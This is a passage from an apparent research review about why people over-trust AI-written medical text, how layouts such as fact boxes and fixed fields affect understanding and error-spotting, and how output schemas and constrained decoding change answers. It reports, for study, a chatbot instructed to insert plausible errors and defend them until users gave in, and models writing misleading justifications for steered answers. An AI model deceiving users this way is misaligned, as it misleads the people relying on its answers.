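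NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap". But both groups in the trial read equally fluent text, so the trial cannot separate the effects of fluency and error.

### Would the same errors from a person do as much damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that the trial shows how wrong information from any source affects a diagnosis. Bad advice from a senior colleague may also worsen a physician's diagnosis, but nobody would call that automation bias.

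The registration lists only two groups, and both had ChatGPT. Separating the effect of wrong information from the effect of its coming from an AI would require a third group that received the same flawed recommendations but believed a human specialist had written them. Suppose that physicians scored 85 percent with sound advice and 73 percent with flawed advice from an AI. If the third group also scored 73, the advice coming from an AI would have added nothing to the harm. If it scored 81, then 4 of the 12 lost points would be due to the wrong information and 8 to its coming from an AI.

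A fourth group with no advice would also be useful. Without one, we cannot tell whether physicians with half-wrong advice did worse than they would have done on their own.

The best remedy for over-trust depends on its cause. If people defer to AI in particular, reminding them that a machine wrote the text, or prompting them to think again, might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tests one such prompt on 72 physicians. If people believe any competent-looking advice, telling them that it came from an AI will do little, and developers would do better to reduce the errors or make them easier to check for.

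### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no training in medicine or AI. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 300 lay readers. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the AI answers into a high-accuracy group (56 percent) and a low-accuracy group (44 percent).

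In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, as if they had tossed a coin, but they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, a new set of participants rated answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
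| "Valid" (share of yes votes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understandable (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers found the low-accuracy AI answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and rated them about as highly on everything else. They rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher, but still judged 87 percent of the low-accuracy ones valid.

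In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's one-sentence answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer is easier to read than the doctor's, and its caution sounds responsible, but it leaves the patient considering the wrong operation.

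The study's title claims that people see AI answers as just as valid as doctors' answers "despite low accuracy", which overstates the evidence. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians who judged them also knew an AI had written them. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some full of typing errors, and those doctors would probably write differently to their own patients. The participants only imagined being patients and reported what they would do, so the study did not measure their actual behavior.

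The third experiment bears on the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with help from an AI. The labels made little difference overall. For AI answers, their only effect was that the doctor label made high-accuracy answers seem more trustworthy. Participants did not trust answers more when they were labelled as AI, which suggests that they believed inaccurate answers because the answers seemed good.

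### Advice under an organisation's name

Patients may also see AI-generated text under a name they already trust. If a hospital put the lung summary on its website, the patient could reasonably assume that someone there had checked it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to such "organisation-backed" advisers, which they define as systems that people reasonably assume provide information on an organisation's behalf.

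The review found little direct evidence. Field studies of these advisers are rare, and nobody has established whether people scrutinise them less than they would an ordinary search engine. Most of the 18 studies reviewed come from neighbouring settings, such as AI-assisted search or quizzes with a chatbot, so it is too early to say how much a hospital's logo adds to trust.

Blanchard and colleagues also argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong stage. They distinguish verification and reliance from an earlier step, scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may need checking. By their classification, all 18 studies measured reliance, but only six measured verification and two measured scepticism. If patients follow a faulty summary, such studies usually cannot show whether the patients never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the mistake.

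Trusted names are still a concern, because an organisation that advertises its AI adviser as reliable encourages people to treat the answers as already checked. Blanchard and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because they were more likely to see it as magical. The people worst at spotting errors may therefore be the least inclined to look for them, although nobody has yet studied receptivity and reliance together.

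In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website. The correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

### What over-reliance looks like on screen

Because a final decision shows little about how someone reached it, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did while they worked with a chatbot. The participants, recruited at two universities, ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged.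 For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance by how many of these errors participants left in their final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot.

A browser extension logged every click, scroll, paste and pause. Software then grouped similar sequences, and the researchers looked for those that went with high or low over-reliance. They found five:

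- **Copying and pasting.** In trip planning, the most over-reliant people pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. The least over-reliant pasted one to three and sometimes edited them.
- **Reading the task first.** People who began by scrolling through the instructions or the article tended to rely less on wrong answers.
- **Going back for every step.** In the survival task, over-reliant people returned to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked. Others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
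- **Rough editing.** In the summary task, over-reliant people scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others corrected single words and phrases.
- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Some over-reliant people paused, questioned the chatbot about its answer, and accepted it anyway.

The last pattern is the most worrying, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another wrote that they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and that "it convinced me". In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, these people were sceptical but did not manage to verify. They raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the mistake, which had been instructed to defend it.

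The lung patient could make the same mistake by asking the chatbot, "Are you sure I don't need another scan?" A confident reply would feel like a second opinion, even though the same chatbot gave both answers.

These patterns are only clues. Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, and someone who had already checked an answer might also paste it in one block. Participants had 15 minutes per task and instructions to use the chatbot, so some may simply have been in a hurry. A chatbot that admits its mistakes when challenged might also have changed the outcome for those who asked. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

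All of this research also concerns people who accepted false statements. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shekar and colleagues measured whether readers notice when an AI leaves out something important. Lay readers may find omissions even harder to catch than false statements, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

### Why clear text can raise trust

Safeguards that make text easier to follow may also make it easier to believe. In the German waiting-room study, the simplified brain-scan report scored higher than the original for both clarity and trust. Reber and Schwarz reported a similar effect in 1999 with short statements, which people were more likely to judge true if the text colour made them easy to read. People seem to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, even when the two are unrelated.

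In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) examined the link between understanding and trust. In August 2026 they showed 128 people seven charts, each explaining how an AI model made its predictions. One chart showed which factors had shaped an estimate of a patient's heart attack risk. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations all had the same six headings, from what the AI is for to what the result means in practice.

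After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people who had rarely used tools for explaining AI predictions.

Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in trust went through perceived understanding. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not:

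1. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points.
2. Each additional point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 more points of trust.
3. The part that passes through understanding is therefore 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239 points.

Perceived understanding accounted for all but 0.016 points of the 0.255-point total gain in trust in this analysis, and that remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. This does not prove that feeling better informed *caused* people to trust more, because Truss and colleagues measured understanding but did not vary it independently. Someone who liked the explanation for another reason might have rated both their understanding and their trust higher.

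The study also did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. The model's predictions were the same with and without the explanations, so people trusted them more even though they were no more accurate. That is an improvement only if people had trusted the predictions too little before, and it makes any existing over-trust worse. Truss and colleagues did not ask comprehension questions, include wrong predictions for people to catch, or observe any decisions. They acknowledge that the explanations may have given readers only an illusion of understanding.

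Two details make the second possibility plausible. People spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them may have skimmed the added text. The researchers had also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In explaining a system for inspecting circuit boards, for example, it wrote that the charts had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. Reports like this could raise readers' trust even if they learned nothing about how to read the chart.

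Readers in a study by Shekar and colleagues found low-accuracy AI answers almost as easy to understand as high-accuracy ones, so ease of understanding was a very poor guide to which answers to believe.

### Readers who trust too little

Some people trust AI-generated text too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six cases to diagnose, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the trial's median scores as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

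Some of them may have rejected correct advice. Others may have asked questions too narrow to get good advice, as many people did in the Oxford study. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but neither is over-trust.

Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues showed a clearer bias against AI. Those who knew the source of the answers rated the AI's as less accurate and less complete than the doctors', while those who did not know the source saw no significant difference. Such suspicion helps doctors catch errors, but it can also lead them to dismiss good answers.

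Errors also affect ordinary users' trust to different degrees. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. When asked how its false but plausible statements had affected their trust, 49 percent of the users said it had not changed, 20 percent said it had fallen slightly, and 31 percent said it had fallen considerably.

Some survey respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes. One reported trusting ChatGPT completely if a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be correct. Others lost trust in AI answers generally. After seeing an example in the survey, one wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. A single bad example is weak evidence about earlier answers, so this reaction is closer to undertrust than to calibration. The survey recruited people through a university,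 LinkedIn and email. It recorded what they said about their trust and did not measure how often they accept wrong answers.

### When more reliance is reasonable

How much trust an answer deserves depends on how often the model is right. In August 2026, Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, discussed a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reader who accepts nearly every answer may be acting sensibly on tasks where the AI is better.

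A person can improve on a more accurate AI only by recognising its mistakes, which is hard even with some training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students worked through diagnoses with a chatbot after a lecture on its limits. The AI made them more accurate overall, but they could not reliably tell when it was helping and when it was misleading them.

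Experiments on over-trust measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, so they include many errors. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong. These experiments don't measure how often people come to harm, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong in actual use.

Suppose readers accept 90 percent of wrong answers. If a model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, they will accept 18 wrong answers. If a later model gets only one wrong, they will accept 0.9 on average. The rate of over-reliance is 90 percent in both cases, but readers accept a twentieth as many wrong answers from the second model.

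Better models do not make checking pointless. A long run of correct answers can itself lower a reader's guard, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. And some mistakes are serious enough to justify looking for them even if they are rare. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose one in 100 AI-written summaries gives the wrong date for the next scan, and comparing a summary with the radiologist's report takes a minute and always reveals the mistake. Patients will then spend an average of 100 minutes for each error they catch. That is well worth the time if it prevents a missed cancer, but not if the AI was only suggesting what to cook for dinner.

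## Does a fixed layout help people understand and check an answer?

A fixed layout can make AI-generated text easier to check by helping readers quickly find the line they need. It may also make the text easier to understand, or make errors and omissions easier to notice. These benefits arise in different ways, so a layout can provide one without another.

Keeping fields in a fixed order mainly helps people who read many summaries. A clinician who reads thirty lung summaries a day soon learns that the follow-up date is in the last field and goes straight to it. A patient who reads only one summary still benefits from the headings, but it makes little difference to them whether the order is the same every time.

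A fixed layout may help people understand an answer because each field holds a small amount of text about one thing, so the reader has less to keep in mind. But it can also separate related facts. In the lung summary, "a few grow" is in one field and "have a repeat scan" is in another, so the patient has to work out that the scan is meant to show whether this spot is one of the few that grow.

A fixed layout makes an omission easier to notice because it leaves a blank field. If the field for the next scan is blank, a patient can see that the date is missing, whereas a paragraph that never mentions a date may look complete. But this works only for items the designer thought of. A summary with no field for other findings can omit a swollen lymph node and still have every field filled. Blank fields also don't help readers notice wrong entries, including a model's guesses, because those fields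 are filled.

### Finding the right line

In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, Busch, Marka and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama 4 Scout to sort five invented cancer reports into fixed templates. The templates had sections for the patient's history, the imaging technique, comparison with earlier scans, the findings and the impression. At a university hospital in Munich, 66 people rated the original free-text reports from 1 to 9 on 12 qualities, then rated the restructured versions at least four weeks later.

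The average rating for ease of finding information rose from 6.0 to 7.1. Clarity of wording improved less, from 6.8 to 7.3, and the rise in readability, from 6.5 to 6.8, could be due to chance. This pattern would make sense if the template mostly helps people know where to look, since moving a sentence under a heading does not make it easier to read.

Busch and colleagues also report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a rating of 6 or higher for structured and free-text reports. The ratio was 4.31 for findability, 1.70 for clarity and 1.15 for readability. If a reader gave half of the free-text reports at least a 6 for findability, a ratio of 4.31 implies that the same reader would give about 81 percent of the structured reports at least a 6, so good ratings would be more common but not four times as common.

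The benefit varied by profession:

| Readers | Findability, free text | Findability, structured | Qualities rated reliably higher (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 radiologists | 5.8 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 12 radiology technologists | 6.0 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 8 oncologists | 6.9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 24 medical students | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7 |

Technologists, who work with the scanners, gained the most from the fixed layout. Busch and colleagues suggest that technologists have less practice with free-text reports, while radiologists can find what they need even in a disorganised one. The oncologists already rated the free text fairly highly, and the study included only eight of them, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

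Everyone saw the free-text reports first, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the cases or the questionnaire. Familiarity probably does not explain all of it, because the ratings did not all rise equally, but only a study that varied the order could settle this. Participants also rated for themselves how easy it was to find information, and nobody timed them or checked what they found.

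No patients took part. The professionals rated how suitable the reports were for communicating with patients, giving free text 4.9 and the structured version 5.9. That is a clear improvement, but 5.9 was the structured reports' lowest score across the 12 qualities.

### Layouts for lay readers

The drug facts box is a well-known model for presenting information to the public. Researchers at Dartmouth Medical School modelled it on the nutrition label on packaged food. The one-page table lists a drug's benefits and side effects, with results for people who took the drug next to results for people who did not. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two randomised trials of the box in the United States. The trials included 231 and 219 adults, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*.

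In the first trial, 70 percent of people who saw the boxes recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective than another, compared with 8 percent of those who saw advertisements with the usual small print. Steven Woloshin, who helped invent the boxes, told the radio station WFDD that 68 percent of people picked the better drug with the boxes, compared with about 30 percent without them. In the second trial, 72 percent of people with a box correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 percent of those without one.

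The layout alone doesn't explain these gains, because the advertisements gave no figures for how well the drugs worked. The trials mainly show the value of a format that requires the writer to include such figures. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, gives the example of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its box states that the drug's two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. An advertiser could leave that out, but a box with no entry under "benefits" would look odd.

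Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) tested the layout alone in *Risk communication in tables versus text* by rewriting two fact boxes as ordinary text. They randomly gave 2,305 UK adults either a box or the matching text, about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people. Participants then answered 12 questions with the information still in front of them. Readers of the boxes got 79.6 percent right and readers of the text 69.7 percent, a difference of about one question in 12. The boxes seemed to help people at every level of education, but six weeks later both groups remembered little.

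This is strong evidence that layout can improve understanding even when the content stays the same. It also suggests that ten percentage points or so is a more realistic effect size than the roughly sixty in the earlier trials.

However, a table does not correct misleading wording. Both versions gave results "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" people, and about 8 percent of those who left comments complained about the sample size, often because they mistook these figures for the number of people studied. The complaint was about as common among readers of the box as among readers of the text.

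Tables are not always better than ordinary text, either. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a 2021 review, covers three comparisons of the two. People who saw a table answered more questions correctly about ear infections (85 percent against 72 percent), almost the same number about breast cancer (60 against 61 percent), and slightly fewer about prostate cancer (61 against 64 percent). Tables may help most when readers have to compare options, such as taking antibiotics or not. The lung summary recommends only one course of action, so a table may help its readers less.

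### When a table becomes too complex

Medical researchers have their own fixed format, the summary-of-findings table promoted by GRADE, an international working group on rating medical evidence. Each row covers one outcome, such as deaths or side effects, and gives the size of the treatment's effect and the certainty of the evidence. The certainty rating is much like the "how sure" field in the lung summary.

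*The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a 2022 review, describes two small trials in which Rosenbaum and colleagues added such a table to a medical review. In the second trial, 93 percent of readers with the table correctly stated the risk for patients in the control group, compared with 44 percent without it. The shares who correctly stated the risk for treated patients were 87 and 11 percent. Two other studies in the review found no significant difference between the formats they compared.

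The details of the table also affect how well readers understand it. In another trial in the same review, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues compared the standard table with one that presented seven items differently. Readers of the two versions did about equally well on three of the seven comprehension questions, but many more readers of the new version understood the difference in risk and the quality of the evidence.

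Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions*, tested four summary-of-findings tables on 40 experts in medical evidence, 40 clinicians and 40 members of the public. With the simplest table, where each answer was in a single cell, about 95 percent of participants answered correctly. With the hardest table, 34 percent got one of the questions wrong. All three groups had more trouble when they had to combine information from several cells. The experts spent less time on irrelevant cells but still made mistakes.

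The test was harder than ordinary reading because the cells were blurred and participants could reveal only one at a time. But most members of the public who took part had university degrees, so a more typical group might have struggled more. The results suggest that a table makes it easy to look up a fact but leaves the reader to connect the facts. For a patient, a sentence explaining why the scan is necessary may be more useful than another field.

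People may also like a table that they struggle to understand. *Facilitating evidence uptake* user-tested review summaries for public health decision-makers. All participants liked the summary-of-findings table, but most had trouble understanding it, so the researchers added a glossary and examples of what the results might mean in practice.

### Privacy policies as nutrition labels

Many people accept privacy policies without specialist knowledge or careful reading, as they do much AI-generated text. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) compared five ways of presenting the policies of OpenAI and TikTok to 454 adults in the UK. One was the original text, and another was a "nutrition label", a table with types of data in the rows and uses or recipients in the columns. Participants could see the exact words of the policy by moving the pointer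 over a cell.

The other formats were the label with a link to the full policy, an interactive chart, and "scrollytelling", in which animations explain the policy as the reader scrolls. Each person saw one format for at least 90 seconds, then answered eight true-or-false questions. They could look back at the policy while answering.

| Format | Estimated correct answers | Perceived clarity (1 to 5) | Mental effort (1 to 5) |
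|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 73.6% | 2.94 | 3.47 |
| Nutrition label | 78.1% | 3.37 | 2.79 |
| Label with link to full text | 75.6% | 3.40 | 2.82 |
| Scrollytelling | 75.5% | 3.45 | 2.85 |
| Interactive chart | 72.7% | 3.43 | 2.91 |

People clearly found the plain text harder work, but they did not score much lower with it. Only the label led to reliably more accurate answers than scrollytelling. Méndez and Such did not test the label directly against the text, and their two analyses differ on whether text did slightly better or slightly worse than scrollytelling. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the label improves understanding.

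Having the full text one click away also made little difference to accuracy, although 90 percent of the people who had the link opened it. They knew they had to answer questions about the policy, which gave them a reason to look that ordinary users may lack.

### Noticing mistakes in an AI's reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested which layouts help readers catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers recruited 50 people through university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and presented its reasoning in six layouts. The researchers then planted a single error in some of the otherwise correct solutions and asked participants to find it.

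The simplest layout gave the answer directly, and another worked through the problem step by step. A third showed one of several attempts and how many of them had reached the same answer. The others began with a plan, split the problem into smaller questions, or applied a general template.

| Layout | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
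| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The layout that began with a plan was the most popular, but people located far more errors with plain steps. Perhaps the plan gave them more text to search or distracted them from the calculation. Added structure doesn't always make errors harder to locate, since breaking the problem into smaller questions worked nearly as well as plain steps. The smaller-questions layout produced the most false alarms, though participants most often named it as the one that made errors easiest to locate.

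Each participant judged each layout only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms between plain steps and smaller questions may reflect the answers of only about three people. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and plans is larger and more convincing. The layouts also differed in wording and length, and for the factual problems Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the layouts. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of layout less well than Brick and colleagues' does.

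A diagram may save readers effort when they compare many explanations. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to solve each problem three times, which gave 12 explanations. Software then merged matching steps into a graph, showing how many explanations contained each step and where they began to disagree. In one tax problem, the explanations split evenly between two answers. The graph showed that the wrong answer came from a calculation that only two of the 12 contained.

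Eighteen students used these graphs, the 12 explanations with a count of the answers, or a transcript of the models debating. They had to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the point where the answers diverged. Accuracy was almost the same in all three formats, at 82, 82 and 79 percent. But students took a median of 3.4 minutes per problem with the graph, compared with 5.1 with the separate explanations and 4.4 with the debate, and 14 of the 18 preferred the graph.

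The students did not understand the reasoning any better, but they had more time left to check it. We don't know whether they would use that time, because they were not asked to decide which answer was right. A step that appears in many explanations can still be wrong if the models make the same mistake, so a reader who treats the number of explanations as proof could be misled.

### Noticing what is missing

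A template may keep writers from leaving out information. *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs* (Schnitzer, Forster and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 ordinary dental X-ray reports with new versions that a dentist wrote using a template. The template prompted the dentist to consider items such as fillings and bone loss. Two other dentists, who could see the X-rays, judged that 91 percent of the ordinary reports lacked essential information, while 96 percent of the structured ones were complete.

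This benefit depends on the writer having access to the X-ray. A language model that restructures a written report can only rearrange what the report contains, unless it invents something. Its template can show that something is missing, and the model in the Munich study was told to write "N/A" for anything the source did not mention. Busch and colleagues did not test whether readers noticed these entries or understood what they meant.

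An accident in the fact-box trial suggests that readers can easily overlook missing information when it isn't labeled as missing. Brick and colleagues had meant to show everyone the sources of the medical figures, but the survey company left them out. Only about 3 percent of the people who left comments mentioned the omission. Others may have noticed and said nothing, but a line reading "Source: not given" would have been harder to miss.

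Readers can miss useful information. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, Australian focus groups compared versions of a medicine leaflet. Only one version described the medicine's benefits, and nobody noticed this until the researchers pointed it out. Most people preferred the simple table in another version. Asking people which layout they like is therefore a poor way to find out whether it contains what they need.

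### Does tidy formatting make weak content look reliable?

In the Munich study, ratings rose from 6.5 to 7.2 for completeness and from 6.3 to 7.0 for precision, even though the model was supposed to preserve the content of the reports. The small amount of standard wording in some templates may have contributed, as may the fixed order. The reports probably looked more complete partly because they were better organised. Busch and colleagues warn that the higher ratings do not show that the model avoided errors or omissions.

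The dentists in Schnitzer and colleagues' study also trusted the structured reports more, rating their trust at almost 6 on a six-point scale, compared with about 4 for the ordinary reports. Some of this extra trust was deserved, because the structured reports contained more information. But the dentists said they could decide on treatment almost as often with the ordinary reports (98 percent) as with the structured ones (99 percent).

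The effect on trust disappeared when both formats had the same content. Brick and colleagues found average trust of 3.56 out of 5 for the fact boxes and 3.59 for the text, and the format did not change people's decisions about treatment. Méndez and Such found no reliable effect of format on trust in the company behind the policy. So a neat table does not automatically make people more trusting. But both studies used accurate material, so neither tested whether a neat table makes a false statement more believable.

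In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human evaluators and AI judges favoured chatbot answers with features such as lists, bold text and links. Developers train chatbots on such preferences, which may teach the models to use lists even where a paragraph would be clearer. Preferring a list is not necessarily a mistake, since a list can be easier to use, but evaluators may also give a weak answer a higher score because it looks organised.

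AI judges can favour length as well. Parulekar and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between the best-supported explanation for an answer and another explanation for the same answer. It chose the best-supported one 57 percent of the time, or an estimated 61 percent after they corrected for length and presentation order. A developer who uses an AI judge to choose between layouts should make similar corrections.

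None of these experiments compared how well patients noticed errors and omissions in the same chatbot answer written as prose and laid out in fixed fields. For the lung summary, a developer could prepare a correct version, one with the wrong date for the next scan and one with no date, each in both layouts. Different patients would read each version, say when the next scan was due, and mark anything they wanted to check against the radiologist's report. If patients found the date faster in the fixed fields but were just as likely to accept a wrong one, the layout would have made the summary more convenient but not safer.

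## What does a required schema do to the content of the answer?

A fixed format can change the answer as well as how people read it. Sorting finished sentences under headings leaves the sentences unchanged, but a model that has to fill in an output schema generates its answer in that form. This improves some answers and makes others worse. If the schema requires a fact that the source lacks, the model can comply only by making one up.

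### How constrained decoding works

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks:

1. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
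3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text, and returns to step 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express steps 2 and 3 as a formula. In simpler notation:

P′(t) = P(t) ÷ Z if the schema permits token t, and P′(t) = 0 if it does not.

P(t) is the model's original probability for the token, and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted tokens.

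Suppose a field in the lung summary asks whether the radiologist recommends another scan, and the schema permits only "yes" or "no". The patient has pasted in the first page of the report, but the recommendation is on the second. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three tokens have any chance of coming next:

| Token | Original probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "unstated" | 0.90 | 0 |
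| "no" | 0.07 | 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.70 |
| "yes" | 0.03 | 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30 |

Z is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, so when the software blocks the only answer that the first page supports, the probability of "no" rises from 7 to 70 percent. The entry will fit the schema but will be a guess. The patient cannot tell this "no" from one that the model gave a probability of 99 percent before any blocking.

Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents that take food orders, describes the limits of such a schema. A schema can ensure that the quantity is a whole number, but it cannot stop the model from adding pineapple that the customer did not order.

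Blocking tokens helps when the schema permits the right answer. Suppose the patient pastes in both pages, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, "no" 0.05, and "The", which would start a full sentence, 0.15. If the software blocks "The", the probability of the correct "yes" rises to 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.94.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The probability of a complete answer under constrained decoding is its original probability divided by the Z of each step. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same. They also tested eleven models on tasks such as joining the last letters of four names. On that task, a schema that permitted only four-letter answers made the models more accurate because it excluded some wrong answers.

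The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If "unstated" is correct and the schema excludes it, the model cannot give that answer, however capable it is. The proof also compares the same prompt and the same reasoning with and without blocking, so it doesn't cover cases where a schema changes the order in which the model writes, or where the request for a format changes how the model approaches the task.

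### Answers written before their reasons

A model generates each token from the text before it, so later fields can't affect earlier ones. If a schema puts "answer" before "reason", the model writes the answer before any reasoning, and the reason can only justify that answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models that had been steered towards wrong answers wrote plausible but misleading justifications for them.

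In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how output formats affect accuracy. In one task, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words, using a setting that guarantees valid JSON. Every reply put "answer" before "reason", so the model answered before writing out any reasoning. It did much worse than when the researchers asked for JSON without enforcing it.

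*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) measured how much a reasoning field can help when it comes before the answer. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, for instance a conclusion followed by a reason. With only a field for the category, GPT-4.1 got 77.1 percent right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 53.8 percent. Requiring a reasoning field before the category raised these scores to 97.9 and 77.5 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored close to 100 percent without the reasoning field, so the task was too easy to show whether it would help them.

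The original lung summary has a similar flaw. Its "how sure" field comes before "what was not checked", so the model enters "high" before listing the earlier scans it never saw. Swapping the two fields would at least make the model list the gaps before it rates its confidence. Field order matters less for a model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gained 17.5 points from Lin's reasoning field with its own reasoning switched on.

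An app can show the patient the fields in a different order from the one the model generates them in. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, has an example in which the model writes out the steps for solving an equation before the final answer, but an app could show the answer first. For the lung summary, the model could begin by copying the report's passage on follow-up, while the app displays the date of the next scan at the top.

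### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Tam and colleagues found that a required format can make a model reason less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76.0 percent of school maths problems correctly in ordinary text, but only 49.3 percent when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so parsing errors don't explain the gap. On some classification tasks, a required format improved accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, chose more accurately among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode, probably because the format restricted it to the available options.

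Many researchers blamed constrained decoding for the losses. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) tested this by comparing runs in which the prompt only asked for a format with runs in which software also enforced it through constrained decoding. Ten models were given writing tasks and problems in maths, science and logic. They answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

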